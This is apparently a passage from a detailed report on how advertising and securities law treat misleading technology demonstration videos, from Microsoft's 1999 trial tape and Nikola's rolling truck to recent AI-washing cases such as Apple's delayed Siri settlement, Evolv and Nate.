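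It is unclear how unreliable a product must be before a film of a success becomes misleading. The film is clearly misleading if the product fails 95% of the time. A robot that works eight times in ten "generally" works, but a household that uses it daily would have to clear up after it more than once a week. The test in the heat pump example is what buyers can generally expect, which suits savings in dollars better than a chore that either gets done or doesn't.

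The FTC also judges advertising aimed at a particular group by that group's understanding, so a clip could be acceptable when shown to robotics researchers but not when placed above an order button. Companies post their films on social media, however, where researchers and households both see them, and nobody knows which group the FTC would choose.

Many companies publish demonstration videos long before they have anything to sell. The FTC limits its advertising policies to commercial speech, which it identifies by weighing several factors, and a company could argue that such a video is a research result instead. That argument would be much weaker once the company took deposits, and it would not help against a securities regulator, since investors can buy shares in a company that has no product.

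The FTC may find it easiest to challenge a robot demonstration video for lack of substantiation. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* declares it unlawful to make an objective claim without having competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. The FTC would still have to establish that the video implies a claim about reliability, but it would not need to prove how often the robot fails. It could ask the company for its test results, and a company that had kept none would lose.

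### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law deals with omissions more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the basis for national laws on these practices in the member states. The UK implemented it through regulations while it was a member, then replaced them with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which took effect on 6 April 2025.

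| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counts | Consumers acting reasonably, including a significant minority | The average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect | The average consumer, defined in much the same way |
| When missing information counts | When the advertisement is misleading without it | When the average consumer needs it, in context, for an informed decision | When the average consumer needs it for an informed decision |
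| Must it be likely to change a decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for material information missing from an "invitation to purchase" |

American law starts with what the advertisement conveys and whether an omission makes it misleading, while Article 7 of the directive starts with the information the buyer needs. Article 7's test is simpler to apply to the table robot, because a household can hardly make an informed decision about a $20,000 machine without some idea of how often it works. A regulator wouldn't first have to show that the film implied anything about reliability. Article 7 also covers information that a trader hides or gives unclearly or too late.

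Article 6, on misleading actions, is almost as useful. A practice can mislead through its overall presentation even if the information in it is factually correct. It may not mislead about, among other things, the results to expect from using a product, or the results and material features of tests carried out on it. A success rate of one in 50 takes could fall into either category.

Companies can defend an omission under Article 7, which requires regulators to allow for the medium's limits of time and space and for anything the trader did to provide the information elsewhere. A company could point to a link below its film. That argument is stronger in Europe than in America, where the Guides treat a disclosure as inadequate if people have to click a link labelled "more" to see it. Google's fuller note about the Gemini film was behind such a button, although the Guides would not have applied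 to Google's own film. Still, a ten-minute launch film has room for one sentence about reliability. The directive also allows puffery, meaning exaggerated statements that are not meant to be taken literally.

In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving the lender Compass Banca that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. This consumer may still seem harder to mislead than the FTC's significant minority, since someone circumspect might know that advertisers choose their best takes. The ruling gives regulators a way to use evidence like Enke's, though they would need to show that the bias was likely to affect the decision in the particular case. The Court has also interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop (*Trento Sviluppo*, 2013), so clicking through from a film to an order page would probably count.

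The UK's exception in the table could matter most to robot makers. It applies to an "invitation to purchase", which is roughly a message that gives a product's characteristics and price in a way that lets people decide whether to buy. Omitting material information from such a message, including the product's main characteristics, is unfair whether or not it would have changed anyone's decision. A film beside a price and an order button could be part of an invitation to purchase. Whether reliability is a "main characteristic" of a home robot is arguable, but it would be strange to list the robot's height and battery life and omit whether it can usually do the housework. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

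In the UK, the ASA applies its own advertising code, which requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them and bars them from exaggerating what a product can do. The ASA can't fine anyone, but it can rule on a single film within months, and it decides for itself how consumers are likely to understand the film.

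## What happened in earlier disputes over technology demonstrations?

Colgate's lawyers argued that a faked test does no harm if the product works. In 1999, Microsoft defended a film on similar grounds, though it had shown the film to a judge as evidence, not to shoppers.

### Microsoft's courtroom tape

The US government had accused Microsoft of illegally bundling its web browser, Internet Explorer, with the Windows operating system to shut out a rival browser from Netscape. Microsoft replied that the browser was part of Windows 98 and that nobody could remove it without doing damage. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and government witness, had written a program to do so with the help of two students. On 1 February, Microsoft played a tape of what it said were the results. As a web page slowly loads, the narrator says it is taking "unusually long" and blames Felten's program.

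The next day the government's lead lawyer, David Boies, froze the tape and pointed to the title bar, the strip of text at the top of a window. Felten's program changed the wording there, but the slow scene showed the original wording, which suggested that Microsoft had filmed ordinary Windows. Jim Allchin, the Microsoft executive who had vouched for the tape under oath, agreed that "they filmed the wrong system", according to the transcript in The Register's *That video* (1999). A company spokesman suggested there might have been a "minor editing problem", according to CNNfn's *Feds question MSFT video* (1999).

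Allchin then offered another explanation, that installing and removing unrelated software had altered the title bar. Siobhan Kennedy, who covered the trial, reported that Boies responded by pointing out five more errors, including a change in the number of desktop icons from shot to shot. Allchin admitted that Microsoft had used several computers. The company had edited the footage to make them look like one, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft Stumbles Through A Tough Week*. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson asked how he could rely on the tape "if you can't tell me it's the same machine".

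Microsoft filmed the tests again overnight on newly bought laptops, with government lawyers and experts watching. But Tech Monitor reported that it kept the government's lawyers out of the room for several hours while Allchin tried the tests in private. The new tape showed real faults in Felten's program and some ways of reaching the web that it had failed to block. Microsoft left out the speed test because the telephone connection ran at a different rate each time, which it said would make a comparison unfair. The same objection applies to the original scene, where the narrator blamed Felten's program for one slow connection. Judge Jackson later found that a revised version of the program made Windows slightly faster on Microsoft's own performance tests.

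A Microsoft spokesman said that the company had made the first tape "to illustrate the points that we had discovered" in its own laboratory tests. Oriol Vinyals later used the same verb, "illustrate", to defend the Gemini film. According to The Register's *Conclusion* (1999), Boies replied, "This is not public relations, this is not sales", because a court needs accurate evidence. A judge can also order a retake and have the other side's experts watch it. Buyers can do neither, though they may also be relying on the film as evidence.

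Boies found a different weakness in Microsoft's other films, which showed the benefits of building the browser into Windows 98. He asked Allchin whether someone with the older Windows 95 could get each benefit by adding Internet Explorer separately, and Allchin said yes twenty times. In The Register's view, these answers did Microsoft more legal damage than the faulty speed test. The scenes could be genuine and still fail to support Microsoft's case, because they left out the comparison with Windows 95 plus Internet Explorer. The following week, according to Nick Patience, another Microsoft executive presented a film about how easily Windows 98 users could get online, but did not know the speed of the modem used in it.

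### The iPhone that was "really fast"

In 2008 Apple ran a British television advertisement for the iPhone 3G, which could use the faster "third-generation" mobile networks. In close-up, the phone opened a news page, a map and a downloaded file, each in a fraction of a second. The voice-over said "really fast" four times, and on-screen text read "Network performance will vary by location". Seventeen viewers complained to the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, that the real phone was slower.

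Apple argued that its advertisement compared the iPhone with the previous model and that people know a 30-second advertisement is simplified, according to The Independent's *Apple iPhone ad withdrawn over speed claims*. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) replied that the advertisement did not mention the older phone. It thought that the pictures and the repeated claim would lead viewers to believe the phone worked "at or near to the speeds shown", according to the ruling quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Watchdog bans iPhone ad*. The ASA barred Apple from showing the advertisement again in that form. It had already banned another iPhone advertisement that summer for claiming that "all the parts of the Internet" were on the phone, which could not run two common kinds of web content. Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *This iPhone ad was banned in Britain*, described the regulator as literal-minded.

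That description is fair to the earlier ruling but less fair to this one. Advertisers routinely cut out waiting, and a viewer watching someone book a hotel on a phone loses nothing if the page loads instantly on film. But here Apple was advertising how short the wait was. The caption didn't help because it told viewers that speeds vary by location, when they needed to know that pages would take longer to load than shown almost everywhere.

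### Siri and the missing failures

Apple launched the iPhone 4S in October 2011 with Siri, a voice assistant. It devoted seven of its ten commercials for the phone to Siri alone. In one called "Rock God", a guitarist asks how to play "London Calling" and "Whole Lotta Love", and Siri promptly supplies the chords. Each commercial ended with the words "sequences shortened".

A Huffington Post blogger repeated the seven commands from "Rock God", an Apple commercial for Siri, and Siri handled two on the first try. When Daniel Balassone, who had bought an iPhone, asked how to play an A chord, Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" Balassone and three other buyers sued Apple in California. They said they had paid extra for the phone because the advertising led them to expect Siri to do such tasks "on a consistent basis".

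Judge Claudia Wilken of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, in February 2014 without hearing evidence. Her reasoning is the closest of any American decision's described here to the case of the table robot's missing takes. American courts require people who allege fraud to specify what was false and why. At an earlier hearing, Wilken had told the buyers to say how often they expected Siri to succeed, asking whether 90% or 50% would be good enough. They never gave a figure. If they meant near-perfection, she wrote, no reasonable consumer would expect it, since people understand that commercials are unlikely to show failed attempts. In her view, Apple had only demonstrated that the phone had the feature. She treated words such as "breakthrough" as puffery.

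The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in 2016, in an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts (*In re*, 2016). Judge Barry Silverman dissented, calling Apple's point that it had never promised consistency "baloney". He wrote that a refrigerator commercial doesn't promise to keep food cold consistently either, but a reasonable person understands that the refrigerator will, especially when the commercial shows it doing so. The court refused a rehearing that May, according to Truth in Advertising's *Apple's Siri*.

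The judges disagreed about whether a demonstration conveys capability or reliability. Silverman's refrigerator example is strong because refrigerators almost always work and everyone knows it. People had much less idea what to expect from a voice assistant in 2011, and Apple's presenter had described Siri at the launch as a "beta", meaning an unfinished version. That supports the majority. But buyers who don't know what to expect from a new product have little to go on except the film. Wilken assumed that viewers allow for failed attempts, and the experiments on selected evidence suggest that many would not, or would not know how much to allow.

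The buyers might have met her demand for a number by repeating every advertised command many times and reporting the success rate. The blogger's two successes in seven tries were a start, but with so few tries the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 71%. Owners of the table robot would have an easier case, because any reasonable household would expect it to succeed more than 1 time in 20.

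The ruling therefore protects a company that shows successes and hides failures, at least against buyers who can't say how often the product fails. It offers much less protection to a company whose product nearly always fails, and none to one that advertises a feature it hasn't released, which was the complaint about Apple's Siri advertisements in 2024. The buyers also lost a claim that Apple had broken a warranty, partly because the law required a specific written promise, which a video that only shows the product working seldom contains.

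### A reflection in a window

Nokia launched the Lumia 920 smartphone in September 2012 and promoted its optical image stabilisation, which steadies the picture when the hand holding the phone shakes. A film compared stabilised and unstabilised footage of a woman riding a bicycle, apparently shot by a companion riding alongside. Journalists at The Verge noticed that a window behind her reflected a van carrying a cameraman with a large professional camera.

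Nokia apologised the day after it launched the Lumia 920. CRN's *Nokia Admits Lumia 920 Demo A Fake, Issues Apology* reports that the company admitted it had not filmed the scene with the phone, "At least, not yet", and wrote that it should have posted a disclaimer. According to Channel 4's *'Faked' video row taints launch of Nokia Lumia* (2012), Nokia reposted the film with a caption calling it a simulation, although copies of the original had already attracted millions of views. IBTimes UK's *Lumia 920* included another video that Nokia said showed the real feature. eWeek reported that a fan later used an actual Lumia to try to show that the phone deserved more credit than Nokia's apology implied.

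No regulator appears to have ruled on the film, so the case set no legal precedent, but it is a clear example of a mock-up. The film's only proof of what the phone's camera could do was the smoothness of the picture, which another camera had produced. By the reasoning in *Colgate-Palmolive*, the film would have been deceptive even if the phone could have matched it.

Boies and The Verge each caught a substitution from a detail the makers had overlooked. If Nokia had instead filmed 50 rides with a real Lumia and published the steadiest, nothing in the video would have revealed the other 49.

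### Game trailers and Steam's rule

Video game trailers create a different problem because studios often release them years before the game is finished. The standard example is *Aliens: Colonial Marines*, which Gearbox Software developed and Sega published in 2013. Sega's trailers used footage from a demonstration version with richer lighting and more detailed scenes than the game that went on sale. After a complaint to the ASA, Sega agreed to add a notice to the online trailers saying they used demonstration footage. Buyers also sued in California, but no court decided whether the trailers were deceptive. Sega's notice was accurate, but it came too late for people who had relied on the trailers when they ordered the game before its release.

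The British studio Hello Games released *No Man's Sky* in 2016. The game's software generates planets and creatures as the player reaches them, so players see different things. Many players were disappointed, and 23 of them complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) about the videos, screenshots and text on the game's page on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

Hello Games sent the ASA a copy of the game, links to videos that players had made, and footage, most of it from a single four-hour session that began at the start of the game. ASA staff then played the game themselves, which is close to the test that viewers of a robot video would want someone to run.

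The staff could not make a ship fly under a rock formation, as one did in a trailer, or find animals that knocked over large trees. A jump between star systems took three to five seconds in the trailer, but some of the staff's jumps took about 16 seconds. The ASA nevertheless cleared the page in November. It reasoned that the description told people the game's worlds were generated by software, so they would expect similar scenes, not those exact creatures or battles. The footage came from the real game on an ordinary computer, and the ASA accepted that advertisers using game footage "would aim to show the product in the best light".

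So the ASA allowed selection, provided that ordinary players would see the same kind of thing. This standard is sensible, and the table robot's film would fail it because most owners would seldom see a cleared table. But the standard is also loose, since Hello Games admitted that the large space battles in its videos were rarer than the small ones, and the ASA did not ask for a figure. Rock Paper Shotgun, in *No Man's Sky advertising complaint not upheld by ASA*, was "not entirely satisfied" with the outcome. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke point out that much of the anger was about features that appeared in pre-launch videos but were missing from the finished game, while the ruling was about the Steam page.

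The same month, Valve, which runs Steam, told developers that the screenshots on a game's page must show the game itself, not concept art, stills from pre-rendered films, or images carrying awards or advertising copy. Valve admitted that some of its own pages broke this rule. MCV's *No Man's Sky steam page ruled as not misleading* links the change to a redesign of the shop. The dispute over *No Man's Sky* may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

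A shop has reasons to write such a rule that a single developer lacks. Steam refunds customers who ask within 14 days of buying a game and have played it for less than two hours, so misleading pictures mean more returns to process. A developer who gives up flattering artwork may lose sales to rivals who keep it, which was Carr's point about honesty in business, but a shop can impose the change on everyone at once. It is also easy to check whether a picture comes from the game. The rule covered screenshots but not trailers, and a developer could still pick the best screenshot out of thousands. Home robots have no equivalent of Steam yet, as makers such as 1X take orders on their own websites.

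### Which captions worked

| Dispute | Caption or explanation | When viewers could read it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 3G | "Network performance will vary by location" | During the advertisement | The ASA decided that it did not correct the impression of speed |
| Siri | "sequences shortened" | At the end of each commercial | The court mentioned it but did not rely on it |
| Nokia | A caption calling the film a simulation | After the exposure | No ruling |
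| *Aliens: Colonial Marines* | A notice that the footage came from a demonstration version | After the game went on sale | Sega's promise to add it resolved the complaint to the ASA |
| *No Man's Sky* | A description of the game as generated by software | Beside the videos | The ASA accepted it as a guide to what players would see |

Of these, only the description of *No Man's Sky* was both early and relevant. Apple's captions were on time, but neither addressed viewers' later complaints. "Sequences shortened" means that Siri takes longer to answer than it does on film, but buyers mainly complained that it often gave the wrong answer or none. Nokia and Sega eventually published captions that would probably have been adequate on the first day, as Nokia more or less admitted.

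Regulators also seem to tolerate inaccuracies about side issues. The ASA objected when Apple cut waiting times from an advertisement about speed, but let Hello Games show a jump between stars that was several times shorter than some players would experience. It thought few people would buy *No Man's Sky* for the speed of the jumps.

### Nikola's truck on a hill

Nikola was an American start-up that planned to build hydrogen-powered electric trucks. In January 2018 its founder and chief executive, Trevor Milton, posted a YouTube film called "Nikola One Electric Semi Truck in motion", a title quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Electric Truck Company To Pay $125 Million Settlement for Misleading Investors*. The truck, which appeared to be cruising along a flat highway, was an inoperable prototype rolling downhill, according to Courthouse News' *Electric vehicle startup Nikola agrees to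 $125M fraud settlement*. The film also showed the words "hydrogen electric" on the side of what Courthouse News describes as a natural-gas vehicle.

Nikola joined the stock market in 2020 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business. That September, Hindenburg Research exposed the film in a report that called Nikola "an intricate fraud". Hindenburg is a short-seller, so it stood to profit if Nikola's shares fell, but Nikola did not deny that the truck in the film had been rolling. Fortune (2021) reported that the shares fell and never recovered.

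Nikola defended the film by pointing to its title, which described the truck as "in motion", and said it had never claimed that the truck was moving under its own power. This is a clear case of paltering, because gravity had set the truck in motion. The film is also worse than the others in this history. Siri answered some of the guitarist's questions, and Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper after a long soak, but Nikola's truck could not drive at all, so filming more takes would not have produced a successful one.

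### Why a film for investors falls under fraud law

Nikola had not yet produced a commercial product when Milton began his publicity campaign, so he could mislead investors but not truck buyers. A company's share price depends on what people believe about its future, and a film that makes a prototype look finished can raise that price much as false financial accounts would.

American securities law covers any such message, whether or not it counts as advertising. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also bans leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the company's statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and whether a truck company's truck can drive clearly qualifies. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024),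 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the ban on omissions, but half-truths do. Nikola was therefore in a much worse legal position after publishing the film than if it had said nothing about the prototype.

A person breaks the rule against misleading investors only by doing so deliberately or recklessly, while the FTC can enforce advertising law without showing any intent. The consequences of breaking the investor rule can be much more serious, however, because deliberate violations are crimes. A founder who knows that a robot fails 19 times out of 20, and posts its one clean run while raising money, risks breaking both laws. An investor who sued would still have to overcome the argument that the clip shows only that the robot can do the task.

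Nikola also argued that the people who invested while it was private had known what the truck could do. If so, the film may not have deceived them, but their knowledge did not help people who bought shares on the open market in 2020.

In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay the SEC $125 million over two years, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that it had violated Rule 10b-5 and related provisions, listed in LexBlog's *Post-SPAC Nikola Settles SEC Inquiry, Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2022). Besides one film, the findings covered Nikola's order book, its ability to make parts itself, its prototypes' refueling time and the risks of a planned partnership. Nikola said it would try to recover the money from Milton, according to FreightWaves' *Nikola settles with SEC, agrees to pay $125M fine over 2 years*. Hindenburg's founder, Nate Anderson, defended the settlement against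 critics who wanted a harsher one, partly because it secured the company's cooperation in the case against Milton.

A federal jury in New York convicted Milton in October 2022 of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities charge. Prosecutors relied on many statements besides the film, and the verdict does not show whether the film alone would have been enough to convict him. In December 2023 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but he remained free during his appeal. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, a month after Nikola filed for bankruptcy. The pardon ended the prosecutors' attempt to make Milton compensate investors, some of whom had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It did not affect the SEC's settlement with the company or change the law that the jury had applied.

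## What have regulators and courts done about AI demonstrations?

The buyers who sued Apple over its first Siri commercials lost because they could not say how often the assistant should have worked. When Apple advertised a new version of Siri in 2024, customers did not need to specify a success rate, because that version was not on the phones they bought.

### The Siri that was not on the phone

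In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of Siri that could draw on the user's emails and messages, understand what was on the screen and operate other apps. It was part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer devices. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) describes one example, in which a user asks about their mother's flight and lunch plans and Siri finds the answers in Mail and Messages. Apple then advertised the new Siri on its website and in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey. In March 2025 it postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for several months, according to Fortune (2026).

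Customers began suing that month. Their lawyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, Danitz, King and colleagues, 2026) sets out the allegation that Apple had shown a fully working assistant that did not yet exist. But Apple executives told *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that the company had filmed working software and then held it back because it was not reliable enough.

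If the buyers are right, the film was a mock-up, or a concept video passed off as a demonstration. If Apple is right, it showed something the software could do at least once but not dependably, as the table robot's clip does. The buyers' lawyers obtained 14,471 documents and Apple's written answers to questions about how the software had developed, but did not say in their public motion what they had learned about the film. The case settled before either side had to prove its version.

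Whether a prototype worked in Apple's offices matters a lot for judging Apple's honesty but less for the buyers' main complaint. They said they had paid for a feature that their phones lacked, which would be true either way.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed Apple's claims in early 2025. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, a commentary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes an "Available Now" banner above a list of features that included the new Siri. Apple released other features on the list in stages over six months. In April 2025, the NAD found that footnotes did not correct the banner's claim and recommended that Apple change or drop several claims.

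Apple also took down the video that the NAD had questioned. Loeb & Loeb attributes the removal to the NAD's recommendations in one passage and to the delay of the features in another. The delay is probably the better explanation, since Apple was already withdrawing its Siri advertisements in March.

### What Apple agreed to pay

Apple agreed to settle in principle in December 2025, before the judge ruled on its request to dismiss the case. The two sides filed the terms on 5 May 2026. Apple will pay $250 million to settle claims over about 37 million phones bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, covering the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16 model. It denies any wrongdoing, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the firms acting for the buyers. An Apple spokesperson said the dispute concerned only two of the dozens of features the company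 had introduced (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*).

The buyers hired an expert, Steven Gaskin, to estimate their loss. He used a survey method called choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price, and their choices are used to estimate what each feature is worth to them. Gaskin estimated that people would pay 5.5% more for an iPhone with "AI Enhanced Siri" than for one with "Basic Siri". At an average price of about $1,110, that is $61 a phone, or $2.26 billion in total. The settlement is about 11% of that total.

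Apple never accepted the 5.5% figure, and no court tested it. The figure measures what people would pay for the feature when it is described to them in a survey, not how much the film persuaded anyone. Some buyers in the class may never have seen the film, though claimants must state that they expected a Siri feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it.

Each claimant should get $25 per phone, rising to as much as $95 if few people claim. The lawyers plan to ask for up to $70 million in fees. After that and other expected costs, about $174 million would remain, enough to pay $25 on nearly 7 million phones, or $95 on about 1.8 million, which is 5% of the phones covered. Clarkson and colleagues listed four earlier settlements over phones and other devices, and in three of them fewer than 4% of those eligible had claimed. If the same happens here, claimants will get the full $95,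 but the judge thought this unlikely because the plan for notifying buyers was so thorough.

Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to the class action settlement on 17 July 2026. She states in the *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that she has not decided the merits. Five of the named buyers had objected that some claims were worth much more than others and that the class should be divided. Wise disagreed, finding that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone.

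The settlement is not yet final. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026). The court has brought the final hearing forward from September 2027 to 24 February 2027, as PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reports. Shareholders' separate lawsuits over the same delay will continue whether or not the court approves the settlement.

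### Does delivering the feature later undo the harm?

Apple said in its defence that it had told customers from the start that the features would arrive over time, that it had already delivered more than 20 of them, and that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri. It also argued that the buyers would have no loss left to claim once the new Siri arrived as a free update. Other companies are likely to find this last argument the most useful, since AI products change so much after people buy them.

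An earlier case gives the argument some support. In *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), a federal court in California refused to let customers sue as a group, holding that after a software update they "now have just what they paid for". Clarkson and colleagues cited the ruling as a reason to settle, because it meant the buyers might prove deception and still receive nothing.

Apple has since announced the new assistant as Siri AI. MacRumors expected it to reach all owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or newer in September 2026, and by October Apple was announcing speakers that came with it. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024 would have waited about two years, which is half the life of a phone kept for four years. Half of the $61 premium is about $30, close to the $25 promised in the settlement. By this rough calculation, late delivery seems to reduce the loss without removing it. Buyers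 who sold their phones before the update got nothing from it.

The defence also confuses whether an advertisement was deceptive with how much the buyer lost. A deceptive advertisement has already misled the customer by the time they pay. The FTC takes a similar view of evidence that an advertiser finds only after making a claim. If later delivery erased the violation, a company could advertise any feature it hoped to finish, and its customers would bear the risk of failure.

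Apple's defence has some merit. A company that eventually delivers what it showed, at no extra charge, deserves better treatment than one that never could have, and a court can reflect this in the amount it awards. But because Apple settled, no court has decided how far the defence goes. The maker of the table robot could therefore still argue that a software update next year will make its film true.

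### Test results with the bad parts removed

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies is the AI case of its that most resembles the table robot's missing takes, although it concerned a written report. Evolv makes walk-through scanners meant to find weapons without making people empty their pockets. Schools make up about half of its business. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were reportedly false.

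A second charge concerned a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university research centre, which Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC said Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the tests, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

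NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares two versions of the report. In the 25-page version, which Evolv released in 2022, the scanner did fairly well. In the 52-page version, which became public only by mistake, the scanner found most guns but missed two very small handguns and detected only 58% of knives.

Evolv had a full set of results and showed the public only the better ones, like the crew that films 50 takes. But it also called the public report independent, a specific claim that the FTC could show to be false. The table robot's maker makes no such claim about its clip. If Evolv had published the short report without describing it, the FTC would have had to argue that readers took it for the complete results, as it has argued in cases against shops that hide their worst customer ratings.

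Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the terms that Evolv and the FTC had agreed in its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance or the results of any test, and it required the company to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv did not have to pay anything. The company told NBC Chicago that the FTC had not challenged "the core efficacy" of its products, which is hard to reconcile with the first charge, that Evolv had made false and unsupported claims about how well the scanners worked.

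Workado's case was about the conditions under which a product works. It sold a tool that was supposed to tell human writing from AI writing with more than 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) reports that the tool's model was tuned only for academic text, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. The tool correctly identified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

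A demonstration that used only student essays might have looked excellent even if every result in it was genuine, just as a robot might if filmed only in the kitchen where it trained. The FTC finalised its order against Workado in August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Workado paid nothing, but it must now describe its evidence on its website within a day of making any claim about how well such a tool works.

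### When people do the work

Two recent FTC settlements concern companies that used AI to help sell ways to make money. One of them, Growth Cave, advertised software that would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reports the FTC's allegation that customers had to upload their own advertisements, book their own appointments and write the messages that the software sent. The hidden worker in humanoid robot demonstrations is usually an operator employed by the company, but Growth Cave's customers allegedly did the work themselves.

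The FTC announced the settlement in January 2026. It estimated that the whole scheme had cost consumers nearly $50 million. The settlement permanently bans the company's two chief executives from selling business opportunities or credit repair, and it requires them to sell property to repay customers.

Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff. The FTC (2025) sued the company in August 2025, alleging that some customers had lost as much as $250,000. Most of the complaint was about promised earnings and about refunds that the company rarely paid. Air AI settled in March 2026 with an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay. CFO Dive reports that they will pay $50,000.

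The shopping app Nate is a closer parallel to a teleoperated robot. Nate told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on a shop's website without human help. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. Prosecutors alleged that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand, while Nate raised more than $40 million.

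If the allegations are accurate, neither a video nor a live trial would have revealed the contractors. An investor could have placed an order with Nate, watched it arrive, and still been wrong about how the product worked. To find out, investors would have needed Nate's internal records, which prosecutors can get through a fraud charge.

### Is the FTC pulling back?

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about the direction of FTC enforcement. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reviews the group of cases that the FTC announced in September 2024 and finds that enforcement has, if anything, intensified. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes narrower enforcement, in which the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do.

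The law firm Skadden's main example is Rytr, a writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive people, because the software could produce thousands of realistic customer reviews. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the review service. On 22 December 2025, without any request from Rytr, the FTC cancelled the order, partly because it "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Skadden found only one or two other cases in the past two decades in which the agency had cancelled an order without being asked.

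The two accounts are compatible. Skadden is referring to cases about what people might do with a tool, and the FTC did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, it said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and Skadden expects it to. A misleading demonstration video would fall under the kind of case the FTC still brings. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, opposed the Rytr order as a commissioner and supported the Evolv case in full.

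It is more doubtful that enforcement has intensified. Fleischaker writes that the FTC started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, but DLA Piper counted only three new ones between April 2025 and early February 2026. For both to be right, the FTC would have had to start about ten in the first three months of 2025. Loeb & Loeb also count more than a dozen, but they include every AI case "brought or resolved" since late 2024. Their total therefore includes settlements of older cases, such as three against sellers of AI business schemes that the FTC filed in 2024 and settled under new leadership in mid-2025. Fleischaker's figure may include these settlements too. These figures suggest that the FTC has continued to bring cases at a modest pace.

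The type of case has changed more than the number of cases. Of the three cases DLA Piper cites, only Workado was about how well a product performed. Growth Cave and Air AI were mainly about income schemes, and none of the three involved a large technology company. Law firms like DLA Piper also sell advice on avoiding such cases, so they have little reason to play down the risk.

Fleischaker points out that the FTC has recently charged companies that supplied misleading marketing material for others to use, on the same legal theory it had applied to Rytr. A robot maker that gives its dealers a deceptive film could therefore be liable for what the dealers do with it, even if it never shows the film to a customer. The FTC has also applied its ordinary standards to claims made to businesses, so a film aimed at warehouse managers would not be exempt.

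### Which actions were about films?

| Case | What regulators, prosecutors or buyers objected to | Film or words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, NAD | How, and how fast, the model appeared to respond | Film | Google unlisted the film, and the NAD made no finding |
| Apple Intelligence, NAD | "Available Now" above features that were not | Mainly words | The NAD recommended changes, and Apple took down a video |
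| Apple Intelligence, class action | A version of Siri missing from the phones | Both | Settlement awaiting final approval |
| Evolv, FTC | Detection claims and an edited test report | Words | Agreed court order, no payment |
| Workado, FTC | 98% accuracy | Words | Agreed order, no payment |
| Growth Cave, FTC | Promises about automation | Words | Lifetime ban and sale of assets |
| Air AI, FTC | Promises about earnings, refunds and replacing staff | Words | Ban and $50,000 |
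| Nate, prosecutors and SEC | AI purchases allegedly made by people | Words | Charges filed in April 2025 |
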